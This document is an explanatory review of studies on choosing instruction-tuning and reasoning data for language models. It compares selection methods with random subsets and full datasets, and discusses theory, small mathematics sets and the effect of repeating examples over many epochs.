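In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared selection methods with random selection on much larger pools. (This is not the Xia who led LESS.) One was OpenHermes 2.5, about a million mostly machine-written examples from 16 sources. The other was about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. From each pool, they selected 10,000 examples with each method and drew five random subsets of the same size. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B and averaged six scores for reasoning, mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. The table shows each result minus the average of the five random runs.

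| Training data | Qwen2, OpenHermes | Llama 3, OpenHermes | Qwen2, WildChat | Llama 3, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | −2.6 | −2.2 | −5.3 | +0.2 |
| IFD | −3.0 | −4.3 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| SelectIT | −0.1 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| Highest loss | −4.1 | −5.4 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| DiverseEvol | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| ZIP | +0.7 | −0.1 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| All data | +1.6 | +4.2 | +2.5 | +1.2 |

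SelectIT has a model rate the examples itself, and DiverseEvol repeatedly adds examples far from those it already has. ZIP doesn't use a language model; it looks for a set of texts that a compression program can't shrink much. No method beats random selection by more than one point in all four columns, though ZIP comes closest.

Xia and colleagues add that no method was significantly better than random, but their test had almost no chance of finding a difference. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the numbers in one group tend to be larger than those in another, and they pooled the scores from all the benchmarks within each group. Scores vary widely between benchmarks. After training on the random subsets of OpenHermes, for example, Qwen2 averages about 36 on the strict instruction-following score and about 83 on grade-school mathematics. With that much variation in each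 group, the test could hardly detect a difference of a point or two between methods.

Suppose a method narrowly beat all five random runs on each of the six scores, and the scores for different benchmarks never overlapped. Its lowest score would beat 5 of the 30 random scores, its next lowest 10, and so on up to 30. It would win 105 of 180 comparisons, compared with 90 expected by chance. The p-value would be about 0.27. To get a p-value below 0.05 with Qwen2 on OpenHermes, the method would have to gain roughly 15 points on every benchmark.

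The selection methods beat all five random runs about as often as expected by luck, but fell below all five much more often than that. A method no different from random would have a one in six chance of beating all five, and the same chance of falling below them all. The table has 24 results for selection methods, so by luck about four should beat all five random runs and about four should fall below them. Five beat them all, and ten fell below them all.

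Training on all the data beat every run on a random subset in all four settings. Both kinds of run lasted three epochs, though, so the model trained on all of OpenHermes also had about a hundred times as many updates as those trained on random subsets of it.

Choosing the longest examples is a crude rule, but it helped one of the two models tested. Xia and colleagues clustered each pool and took the longest examples from each cluster. Llama 3 trained on these examples scored 3.2 points above the random-subset average with OpenHermes data and 2.2 points above it with WildChat data, where it also beat training on the full pool. Qwen2 scored 0.1 points above the random average with OpenHermes and 0.6 points below it with WildChat. Longer examples contain more text, so Llama 3 may have benefited as much from training on more tokens as from better examples.

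In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) used smaller pools but varied more of the setup. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B in over 60 configurations, with four datasets, several budgets and four selection methods. The methods were ratings from a judge model, IFD, longest response, and DEITA, which combines a learned quality score with a rule against near-duplicates. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection, and only on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares two models' responses. Its lead shrank as the budget grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples.

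The rankings were also unstable. On Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by employees of the company Databricks, IFD was the best method for choosing 5,000 examples and the worst for choosing 10,000. A trial at the smaller size would therefore have favored the worst method for the larger one. Success on AlpacaEval was at best weakly correlated with success on IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count. At the larger size, the correlation was close to negative. Both tests are meant to measure instruction following, so a paper that reports only one of them can make a method look good even if it does poorly on the other.

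The scores do carry some useful information, though. Diddee and Ippolito also drew random subsets from the examples that no method had chosen, and models trained on these subsets did worst in most evaluations. An ordinary random subset contains some of the examples the methods would have picked, along with a wider mix of others, and that seems to be good enough.

Diddee and Ippolito found that training on the full datasets did no better than training on a subset on most benchmarks, and sometimes did worse. The full data did consistently better on LLMBar, which tests whether a model can tell which of two responses follows an instruction. They did not tune the training settings for the full datasets, which may have lowered those results.

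### Larger pools help some methods and hurt others

Ivison and colleagues had the largest pool, the 5.8 million examples that went into consideration for Tülu 2, an openly documented chat model. For each of seven benchmarks they selected 10,000 examples and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them, first choosing from a sample of 200,000 and then from the whole pool. These are the average scores:

| Method | Chosen from 200,000 | Chosen from 5.8 million |
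|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced by source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Top-PPL | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Mid-PPL | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
| Embeddings (NV-Embed-v2) | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Embeddings (GTR-base) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Balanced random selection takes the same number of examples from each source dataset, as far as the sources allow. The perplexity methods and IFD score lower than it in both columns, and all three get worse when selecting from the larger pool, even though it includes every example in the smaller one. The likely reason is that 10,000 examples are the top 5% of the smaller pool but the top 0.17% of the larger one, so if the highest scores belong to garbled or bizarre text, more of that text gets selected from the larger pool. A method that looks for examples similar to a target does better with a larger pool,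 because it contains closer matches. With RDS+, the score on grade-school mathematics rose from 20.9 to 33.9, while balanced random selection stayed at about 16.5.

An average over seven benchmarks can also hide opposite results on individual ones. In the larger pool, IFD beat balanced random selection on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, 44.6 to 29.0, but did much worse on the reading-comprehension test SQuAD, 46.6 to 78.0.

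Ivison and colleagues then chose a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven benchmarks, the same size as the mixture that Tülu 2's developers had put together by hand. RDS+ scored 50.9, the hand-made mixture 49.5, balanced random selection 47.5 and IFD 35.7. Training on the entire pool gave 50.8, so RDS+ matched it with 6% of the data, chosen with the benchmarks in mind. With more than a million selected examples, RDS+ did better than the full pool. Only the random figures are averages of several runs, so the 0.1-point gap between RDS+ and the full pool is too small to be meaningful, but its 3.4-point lead over random selection is less likely to be due to chance.

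### Why random subsets do well

The best explanation so far is that a subset works well when it covers the range of examples in the full dataset. Pandia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday and social reasoning, using between 1% and 75% of each set. They compared random subsets with subsets chosen by five methods for picking difficult examples. The random subsets were often the best and never far behind. For most methods, accuracy levelled off by the time half the data was used, so these datasets contain a lot of repetition.

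A random subset roughly keeps the pool's proportions. If 2% of a pool is questions about cooking, 10,000 random examples will include about 200 of them, give or take 14. A method that picks the examples with the highest loss might include none, because the model's loss on cooking questions is already low. The model would then train only on the kinds of text that have high loss, and its output would drift towards them.

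Pandia and colleagues measured coverage by how far the share of examples in each cluster diverged between the subset and the full pool, with lower divergence meaning better coverage. Random subsets always had the best coverage. Across methods and subset sizes, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, depending on the model and dataset, so subsets that represented the pool poorly tended to produce less accurate models.

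Those correlations probably overstate how much coverage matters. Each one combines subsets of very different sizes, and a subset with 75% of the pool will resemble the pool more closely than one with 1%. The larger subset also usually trains a better model because it has more examples. Size alone would therefore produce a strong negative correlation even if coverage didn't matter. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown causation.

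Experiments that change coverage while keeping the size fixed are more convincing. Pandia and colleagues drew one random example from each cluster, which did about as well as plain random selection and better than choosing by difficulty. Taking the example with the highest perplexity from each cluster was no better, and at small sizes it was worse. Xia and colleagues tried a similar fix on OpenHermes, picking the highest-scoring examples within each cluster rather than in the whole pool. For the highest-loss method, this raised Qwen2's average from 54.0 to 57.2 and Llama 3's from 47.6 to 52.5, still below the random averages of 58.1 and 53.0. Spreading the choices across clusters therefore undid most of the harm from the scoring, but the scoring still gave no benefit over random selection.

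If random selection works because it covers the pool, it should do less well when the pool is very mixed and the subset is small, since the subset will then miss some kinds of example by chance. Pandia and colleagues tested this on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, the successor to the Tülu 2 mixture. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, their cluster method beat random selection by 0.2 to 1.4 points at every subset size from 1% to 25%, and with 5% of the data it scored slightly higher than training on all 50,000 examples.

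Results on other benchmarks were less consistent. On HumanEval, which tests the writing of short Python programs, the cluster method was 4.7 points behind random selection at 5% of the data and 3.8 ahead at 10%. At 25% it scored 40.2, against 45.9 for the full set. The same pool is therefore redundant for general knowledge but not for programming. A developer who checked only MMLU would conclude that 95% of the data was useless, and would end up with a model much worse at programming.

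Selecting by difficulty score could also do much worse than random selection on this pool. A model trained on a random 1% of the pool, or 500 examples, scored 47.4 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems. Models trained on the same number of examples scored 11.5 when the examples were selected for high perplexity and 7.5 when they were selected for high variability.

However, a subset can cover the pool without matching its proportions. The Tülu 2 pool consists mostly of two large sources, and a random sample keeps that imbalance. In Ivison and colleagues' run with 326,000 examples, taking equal numbers from each source beat plain random selection by 3.0 points.

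### When 5% beats everything

Papers still report small subsets that beat the full dataset. *T-SHIRT* does so with at most 5% of the data, and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* finds that 10% selections beat the full data on nearly every test with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral. But beating the full data means little if the full data is bad. To judge these results, readers also need to know how a random subset would have done and whether the model had anything to learn from the pool.

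In *The Harder the Better*, Shang, Wei and colleagues (2025) selected 5% of Alpaca, favouring demanding questions that draw on several disciplines. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 39.1 when trained on this subset and 32.8 when trained on all of Alpaca. The same model scored 37.0 when trained on a random 5%, so two thirds of the improvement came from using less data and one third from how the examples were chosen.

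The 8-billion-parameter model in that experiment was Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The Alpaca responses came from an OpenAI model about two years older, and they may well have been worse than what Llama would have written itself. In that case, more training on them would do more damage. Shang and colleagues give no score for the model before fine-tuning, so even their best subset may have made it worse.

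An older model showed the opposite result on the same pool. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the original LLaMA 7B, a base model, on a random 1%, 5%, 10% or 15% of Alpaca produced worse models than the official Alpaca model, which was trained on all of it. The two papers use different evaluations, so the comparison is rough. Still, it makes sense that thousands of mediocre examples would help a base model not yet trained to follow instructions but harm a model already well trained as an assistant.

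Jha, Gupta and Nandi (2025), in *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning*, trained a much smaller model (1.5 billion parameters) separately for four tasks. They divided each dataset into clusters and used reinforcement learning to decide which clusters to include, rewarding choices that lowered validation loss. On every task, the model scored 8 to 11 points lower when trained on a random 5% of the data than on the full dataset, so these datasets were not very redundant for a model of this size.

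Training on the 5% of examples that Jha and colleagues selected clearly beat training on all the data on only one of four tasks, hate speech detection, where it scored 94.0 against 83.2. It was 0.3 points ahead on a second task and lost on the other two by 3.7 and 7.2. Even these results overstate the method's performance, because they come from the best of seven versions on each task, and the best version differed from task to task. On hate speech, the seven versions scored from 50.5 to 94.0. The version that scored 94.0 did slightly worse than a random subset on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A developer has to choose a version before seeing the test results, and would probably score well below the best.

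*SPICE* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence for selection. It selected 10% of a 97,500-example mixture of mathematics, code and general chat without using target examples. The method favours examples whose gradients add new information and penalises those whose gradients conflict with the examples already chosen. Averaged over eight benchmarks and three repetitions, Qwen2-7B scored 58.0 on the selected data, 56.4 on the full data and 55.5 on a random 10%. About half of the lead over random comes from one benchmark, IFEval. Llama 2 7B scored 31.1, 30.8 and 30.1 in the same order. The paper's table gives Llama's gain over the full data as 1.8, but the averages in it differ by 0.3. The paper also tested IFD, LESS and SelectIT on the same pool, and all three came within 0.3 points of random on Qwen2.

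In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 16-billion-parameter model, the largest in these comparisons, on 70,000 examples (3.5%) from a pool of two million. Averaged over five runs, their best selection scored 84.0, a random selection of the same size scored 82.6, and the full pool scored 83.3. Choosing the longest responses, which had helped Llama 3, scored only 74.2. Shu and colleagues cut texts off at 2,048 tokens and didn't cluster the pool first, and either choice might explain the difference from the Llama 3 result.

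Here are the main results side by side. The scores come from different benchmarks, so only comparisons within a row make sense.

| Model and pool | Share kept | All data | Random | Best selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Tülu 2 pool | 6% | 50.8 | 47.5 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Alpaca | 5% | 32.8 | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| MobileLLM 1.5B, hate speech | 5% | 83.2 | 72.6 | 94.0 |
| MobileLLM 1.5B, ANLI | 5% | 64.8 | 54.2 | 57.6 |
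| Qwen2-7B, 97,500 mixed examples | 10% | 56.4 | 55.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, 97,500 mixed examples | 10% | 30.8 | 30.1 | 31.1 |
| Ling-mini 16B, Ling 2.0 pool | 3.5% | 83.3 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

Using all the data beats using a random subset in every row except Alpaca, the only pool where there is good reason to expect the answers to be worse than the model's own. The gap is usually small for models of 7 billion parameters or more, and large for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Apart from Alpaca and hate speech, the best selection beats the full data by at most 1.6 points. That gain is useful if it's real, but researchers have had the most opportunity to pick a favourable setting for the results in the last column.

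### Does it help to know the target?

The methods that did worse than random selection in the larger studies, such as perplexity, IFD and SelectIT, mostly took no account of the model's intended use. RDS+, which had the largest consistent lead, used target examples of the same kind as the test questions. Diddee and Ippolito suggested in 2024 that selection would be more reliable when developers have a specific goal.

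Two of the studies tested LESS, which allows a fairly direct comparison. Ivison and colleagues gave it target examples for each benchmark, and it beat balanced random selection by 2.0 points. Xia and colleagues wanted a model that was good at everything, so they used 1,000 random examples from the pool as targets, and LESS lost to random selection in three of four settings. Targets drawn at random from the pool gave no particular basis for selecting one part of it over another.

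Most examples in a mixed pool aren't relevant to a given task, and targeted selection mostly finds the ones that are. Ivison and colleagues found that for grade-school mathematics, RDS+ selected a much higher proportion of worked solutions than the pool average, and for programming it selected more examples from a dataset of code. The advantage over random selection should shrink as the target gets broader, because more of the pool becomes relevant. It fell from 9.4 points over balanced random selection with a separate dataset for each benchmark to 3.4 with one dataset for all seven, although the combined dataset was also much larger.

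Jain and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the target examples and the pool both came from an instruction dataset called SlimOrca. Random selection should do well there, since every example is already of the right kind. Their method reduced the test loss only slightly more than random selection did.

Even when the target is known, the result can depend on how the selection method turns text into vectors. Ivison and colleagues tested two embedding models with the same target examples and the same round-robin rule. With the larger pool, one scored 46.4 and the other 41.6, barely above random selection. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) argues for studying the choice of vector representation separately from the rule that picks examples, because earlier papers often changed both at once and credited the result to the whole method.

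Shu and colleagues' experiment supports the same point. They selected examples similar to the test questions, which a developer wouldn't normally have, though they didn't use the answers. Even with this advantage, RDS+ scored 82.60, compared with 82.58 for random selection. Their own method beat both by about 1.4 points when they corrected the vectors to remove correlations between dimensions. Some of that lead may be luck, because they tried two versions of the correction and reported the better one.

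If Chang and colleagues' results hold up, a selection method doesn't need a target task to beat a random subset. Their method had no target and beat random selection by 2.5 points on one model and 1.0 on the other. Pandia and colleagues' clustering also had no target, and gave smaller gains on a mixed pool. Both methods take into account how the chosen examples fit together, which IFD and perplexity ignore. There seem to be two ways to beat a random subset. One is to find the part of the pool that matters for a known task, which has produced the larger gains, and the other is to cover the pool more evenly than random selection does.

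It can also lower scores if the target is wrong. Ivison and colleagues repeated their experiment with targets from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, instead of examples matched to the benchmarks. On the Tülu 2 pool this worked nearly as well, with an average of 50.4. On the Tülu 3 pool, with Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the AlpacaEval score to 84.5, compared with 72.4 for balanced random selection. But the score for answering questions in a range of languages fell from 68.8 to 49.4, and the score for reading comprehension fell from 87.4 to 66.3. The overall average was 67.3, more than seven points below random selection.

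## When does training on less data work better?

The experiments so far show that selection sometimes helps, but they don't explain when it should. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, look for the conditions in a model simple enough to solve exactly. They want to explain why, in mathematical reasoning, some researchers get excellent results from about 1,000 examples while others find that a million work better.

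### Keeping the easy examples or the hard ones

In the model, every input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers and belongs to one of two classes. With two numbers, the inputs are points on a sheet of paper, and a straight line through the middle separates the classes. A direction $w_*$, perpendicular to that line, fixes the true class as $y = \mathrm{sign}(x \cdot w_*)$. The training labels come from an imperfect labeller with its own direction, $w_g$, and a selector with a third direction, $w_o$, picks the examples to keep. The quality of the labeller and of the selector is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the true one:

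$$\rho = \cos\angle(w_g, w_*), \qquad \rho_* = \cos\angle(w_o, w_*)$$

When $\rho$ is 1, the labeller makes no errors. Two lines at an angle $\theta$ classify a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of the inputs differently, so the labeller's error rate is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. If its line is 45 degrees from the true one, $\rho$ is 0.71 and a quarter of the labels are wrong.

An example counts as hard if it lies close to the selector's line. Its distance from that line is $|t|$, where $t = x \cdot w_o$. The "keep hard" rule keeps examples with $|t| \le \alpha$, and the "keep easy" rule keeps those with $|t| \ge \alpha$. The threshold $\alpha$ determines the fraction $p$ of examples kept. To keep 10%, $\alpha$ has to be about 0.13 for the hard rule and 1.64 for the easy one. The learner then fits its own line to the kept examples by least squares.

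Dohmatob and colleagues prove which rule gives the lowest test error for a given $p$, when examples are very plentiful compared with $d$:

- If $\rho$ and $\rho_*$ both approach 1, keeping the hard examples is best.
- If $\rho$ is below 1 and $\rho_*$ approaches 1, keeping the easy examples is best.

To see why the second result can occur, suppose the selector is perfect, the labeller is 45 degrees off and the supply of examples is unlimited. The labeller's mistakes cluster near the true line, because its tilt easily puts points there on the wrong side. Among the 10% of examples nearest the line (the hardest), 47.5% have the wrong label, compared with 2.5% of the 10% farthest from it (the easiest). A learner that trains on everything copies the labeller and gets 25% of test inputs wrong. Training on only the hardest 10% also gives an error of about 25%, but training on only the easiest 10%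 lowers it to about 8%.

In this setting, keeping easy examples moves the learner's line towards the selector's, while keeping only the very hardest ones preserves the labeller's. Moving towards the selector's line helps if it is more accurate than the labeller's, but introduces an error if the labels are correct and the selector's line is slightly off.

### Three cases out of four favour keeping everything

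The theorem compares rules that keep the same fraction of examples, so it doesn't show whether discarding any helps. To examine this, Dohmatob and colleagues plot the test error against $p$ in four cases, combining few or many examples with a perfect or a poor labeller. Keeping everything is best when there are few examples, whatever the quality of the labels, and when there are many examples but the labeller is poor. Keeping a small, hard subset is best only when there are many examples and the labels are correct. In that case, points far from the line add little, since almost any sensible line would classify them correctly.

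These plots include only the keep-hard rule and random selection, and when the labeller is poor, the selector is equally poor. The worked case above also has many examples and a poor labeller, but there a perfect selector cuts the error by two thirds by discarding 90% of the data. So "keep everything if the labels are bad" holds for the rules in the plots with a mediocre selector, but not in general. The stated settings for the perfect labeller also contain a mistake. The labeller's direction is the true direction, so the selector must have the same cosine with both, yet the paper gives 0.5 and 1. This may be only a misprint, since the simulated errors match the theoretical curves.

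Dohmatob and colleagues also tested the idea on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. They trained an image classifier, used it to label and select pictures, and then trained a new model on the selected pictures and their new labels. Keeping easy examples worked better when the first classifier had trained on 160,000 pictures, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on all 1.2 million. One would expect this switch as labels improve, although here the selector improved along with the labeller.

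The theory describes a linear classifier, which differs greatly from a language model. The classifier starts from nothing, whereas a language model starts fine-tuning with most of its abilities in place, so the theory doesn't cover examples that only bring out an ability the model already has. Least squares also solves for the final classifier directly, without epochs, so the theory can't address whether to repeat an example. Finally, the theory measures difficulty as distance from a single line, which doesn't capture differences between subjects. In mathematics, a hard geometry problem may teach a model nothing about combinatorics, however good the solution. Dohmatob and colleagues name non-linear models as the next step.

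### A thousand examples of mathematical reasoning

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with 30 questions a year and whole-number answers from 0 to 999, the reported average score is 56.7% after training on 1,000 examples and 50.2% after training on 114,000. On the hardest questions, the reported score is 28.4% with 1,000 examples and 64.9% with a million. One proposed explanation is that the model being trained, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is already strong on most of the questions, so a few hard examples suffice, but is weak on the hardest ones and needs far more data for those.

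In the theory, $\rho$ is the quality of the labels, but this application uses it for the ability of the model before fine-tuning, even though stronger models wrote many of the training solutions. The model also wasn't strong on most of the questions. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured its average score at 14.6%, and it did well on only four of the 30 questions.

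*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning a model on 817 selected mathematics problems worked better than fine-tuning it on 100,000 or more examples. The selection started from tens of millions of problems. It removed those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then those that much stronger models solved too often, and balanced the rest across areas of mathematics. Each remaining problem had a long solution that includes checks of its steps. Fine-tuning on these raised the model's AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%. Training the same model on OpenThoughts-114k, a public set of 114,000 reasoning traces, gave 50.2%. Training it on 100,000 problems from the NuminaMath collection, with shorter worked solutions, gave 6.5%, worse than no fine-tuning.

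Ye and colleagues argue that the model learned its mathematics in pretraining and needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it. As evidence, they trained an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples, and it reached only 10.0%. They also compared three training sets of 500 problems each, all with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Training on past AIME questions gave a score 16 points higher than training on simple questions. This fits the rule of keeping hard examples, but past AIME questions are also the most similar to the test, so difficulty may not fully explain the gain.

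In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a selected subset with a random subset and the whole pool, which LIMO did not do. They collected 59,029 questions and had a Google Gemini model write a reasoning trace for each. After removing badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve, they had 24,496 left. They then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favouring long traces, until they had 1,000. This is hard selection with a rule for variety but no check that the labels are right, and a grader judged only 53.6% of the chosen solutions correct.

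| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Random 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. On AIME, the model trained on the selection solved four more of the 30 questions than the model trained on the random subset, and the model trained on the full pool solved one more than the selection's. The 95% interval for the difference between the full pool and the selection runs from −13 to +20 points, so either could be better. Training on the selection took 7 GPU-hours, compared with 394 for the full pool.

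Dohmatob and colleagues list a score of 56.7% for the model trained on the same 1,000 selected examples, above the 53.3% for the model trained on the full pool. Muennighoff and colleagues got the higher score by appending the word "Wait" at test time whenever the model tried to stop reasoning, so that it would continue. They didn't do this for the full-pool model. Without the added "Wait", the model trained on the 1,000 examples scores lower than the full-pool model.

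### The same models under one test

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same unmodified model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gets 16.5% on AIME in the LIMO paper and 26.7% in the s1 paper. Sun and colleagues therefore ran the public models themselves, with eight attempts per question. They also sorted the questions into 4 easy, 10 medium, 12 hard and 4 extremely hard, based on how well various models did on them.

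| Fine-tuning data | Examples | All 30 questions | 12 hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.6 | 1.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 35.8 | 8.3 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 56.3 | 31.3 |
| LIMO | 817 | 53.8 | 28.1 |
| OpenThinker | about 114,000 | 64.2 | 47.9 |
| OpenThinker2 | about 1 million | 71.7 | 64.6 |

Training on more data gives higher scores both on average and on the hard questions, which resolves most of the puzzle. (Dohmatob and colleagues give the last figure as 64.9.) The OpenThinker model and the 114,000-example run in the LIMO paper used the same base model and dataset, but OpenThinker scores 14 points higher here. LIMO's advantage over the larger dataset may therefore depend a good deal on how Ye and colleagues trained or tested their comparison model.

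The two s1 rows show how much the source of the solutions matters. The s1.1 set has the same 1,000 questions as s1, but its traces come from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini, and its average is 20 points higher. The OpenThinker sets also differ from the others in their questions and filtering, so this table can't isolate the effect of size.

Sun and colleagues isolated it better in their own runs, which all used DeepSeek-R1 traces. They drew examples evenly from different areas of mathematics, preferred long traces, and trained for five epochs.

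| Examples | All 30 questions | 12 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 45.0 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 55.7 | 28.4 |
| 2,000 | 59.6 | 38.5 |
| 5,000 | 62.9 | 47.9 |
| 10,000 | 66.7 | 52.1 |
| 20,000 | 63.8 | 49.0 |

The model trained on 1,000 examples solves 93% of the medium questions, so little is left to gain outside the hard ones. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples adds 11 points to the average, and the 12 hard questions account for about 9.5 of those points. The average over all 30 questions therefore understates how much the extra data helps on the hard ones. None of the fine-tuning sets helped much with the four extremely hard questions, where nearly every score was zero.

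According to Sun and colleagues, hard questions need more data because they have more steps where a model can go wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance of a correct solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. On one geometry question, the LIMO model got four successive parts right 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of the time, which gives a product of 19%. It solved the whole question in one of eight attempts. Models trained on 1,000 examples can often find a solution if they have enough attempts. One of them solved 87% of the AIME questions at least once in 32 attempts per question. Extra examples therefore seem mainly to make each step more reliable.

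Doubling the training data helped more than selecting it, even when the selection used the test questions. Sun and colleagues picked the roughly 1,000 training problems most similar to the hard test questions, which developers shouldn't use to choose training data. The resulting model scored 33.6% on those questions, compared with 28.4% for a model trained on an ordinary set of 1,000 problems and 38.5% for one trained on an ordinary set of 2,000.

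However, the models trained on smaller sets also got fewer updates, about 16 for 100 examples and about 1,560 for 10,000, which may explain some of the difference.

Whether a small set helps depends on the model. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained several reasoning models on the s1.1 examples and averaged their scores on five mathematics tests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B rose from 51.6 to 57.2, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 59.3 to 51.4. The Qwen model's answers also shrank from about 19,700 tokens to 11,900, so it may have copied the examples' shorter style and lost some of its earlier reasoning. The DeepSeek model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, which also wrote the s1.1 solutions, so the examples probably suited it better.

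### Repeating a few examples many times

Training on a small reasoning set usually repeats each example several times. Muennighoff and colleagues trained for five epochs, and Ye and colleagues for 15. To separate the effect of repetition from that of the number of examples, Kopiczko and colleagues drew nested sets of 200 to 51,200 long reasoning traces from the training data of Olmo 3, an openly documented model. They fixed the number of updates and trained at batch size one, so they could train on a set half as large for twice as many epochs.

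When Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 51,200 updates, it scored 12 to 26 points higher, depending on the test, with 128 epochs on 400 examples than with one epoch on 51,200. Most of the gain came by eight epochs. Averaged over GPQA and two years of AIME, accuracy was 17.2% after one epoch, 36.5% after eight epochs on 6,400 examples and 38.4% after 128 epochs on 400. The two Qwen models they tested did worse when examples were repeated too many times. Qwen3-4B peaked at 29.1% with eight epochs and fell to 12.4% with 128.

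Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping when the model's top guess matches nearly every token of the training responses. For Olmo3-7B, the match was 98% at 16 epochs and 100% at 32, and further repetition added almost nothing. The loss on unseen examples similar to the training data rose throughout, normally a sign of overfitting, even as the scores improved. Kopiczko and colleagues tuned the learning rate on the one-epoch run and used it for all the others, which should have favoured the one-epoch run, but it still scored lower.

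The comparison has a serious confound, however. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers. The rest ran into the limit of 30,000 tokens and counted as wrong. After 32 epochs, the figure was 89%. For GPQA, Kopiczko and colleagues report accuracy both over all answers and over the finished ones:

| Epochs × examples | Finished | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
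|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 × 12,800 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Among finished answers, the advantage of repetition disappears. That doesn't prove the models reason equally well, because the one-epoch model probably finished the easier questions more often. But if it were forced to answer the others and merely guessed among the four options, its score would rise from 13.3% to about 31%, and the gap to the 16-epoch model would shrink from 27 points to about 10. So at least 60% of the gap on this test probably comes from the one-epoch model failing to finish its answers. Finishing more answers helps users, but a developer might achieve this more easily by cutting off the reasoning at a limit and making the model give its best answer so far, as Muennighoff and colleagues did.

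More examples also remained useful once the number of epochs was high enough. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on mathematics solutions from Qwen3-8B. Increasing the number of examples from 400 to 1,600 raised average accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%, although the model also received four times as many updates. With solutions from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase raised accuracy only from 20.6% to 20.8%. The model apparently learns most of what it can from a weak teacher's first few hundred solutions.

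### Later tests of repetition and scale

Two months later, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) published a similar experiment in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, using a larger model. (This is not the Ren who wrote the thesis on learning dynamics.) They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics traces in three ways, each with 640 updates.

| Examples | Epochs | Batch size | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
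|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 59.9 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 46.8 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 63.3 |

The first two runs process the same number of examples, counting repeats, and the one that repeats a smaller dataset scores 13 points higher on both tests. The third run scores higher still, so the larger dataset is worth having if the developer has enough compute for eight passes over it. The third run processes eight times as many examples as each of the others, but with the same number of updates and epochs as the first.

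Unfinished answers may also be inflating the gap here. Ren and colleagues found that during training, answers first became much longer, as the models tried unproductive approaches, and then became shorter and more accurate. Scores were often lowest when the answers were longest. On several tests outside mathematics, scores fell below the base model's before rising above them. A developer who stopped training during the dip would conclude that the data was harmful.

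Repeating the data for sixteen epochs did no harm under the usual schedule, in which the learning rate declines towards zero. When the learning rate stayed high, however, performance eventually dropped on most tests, including mathematics.

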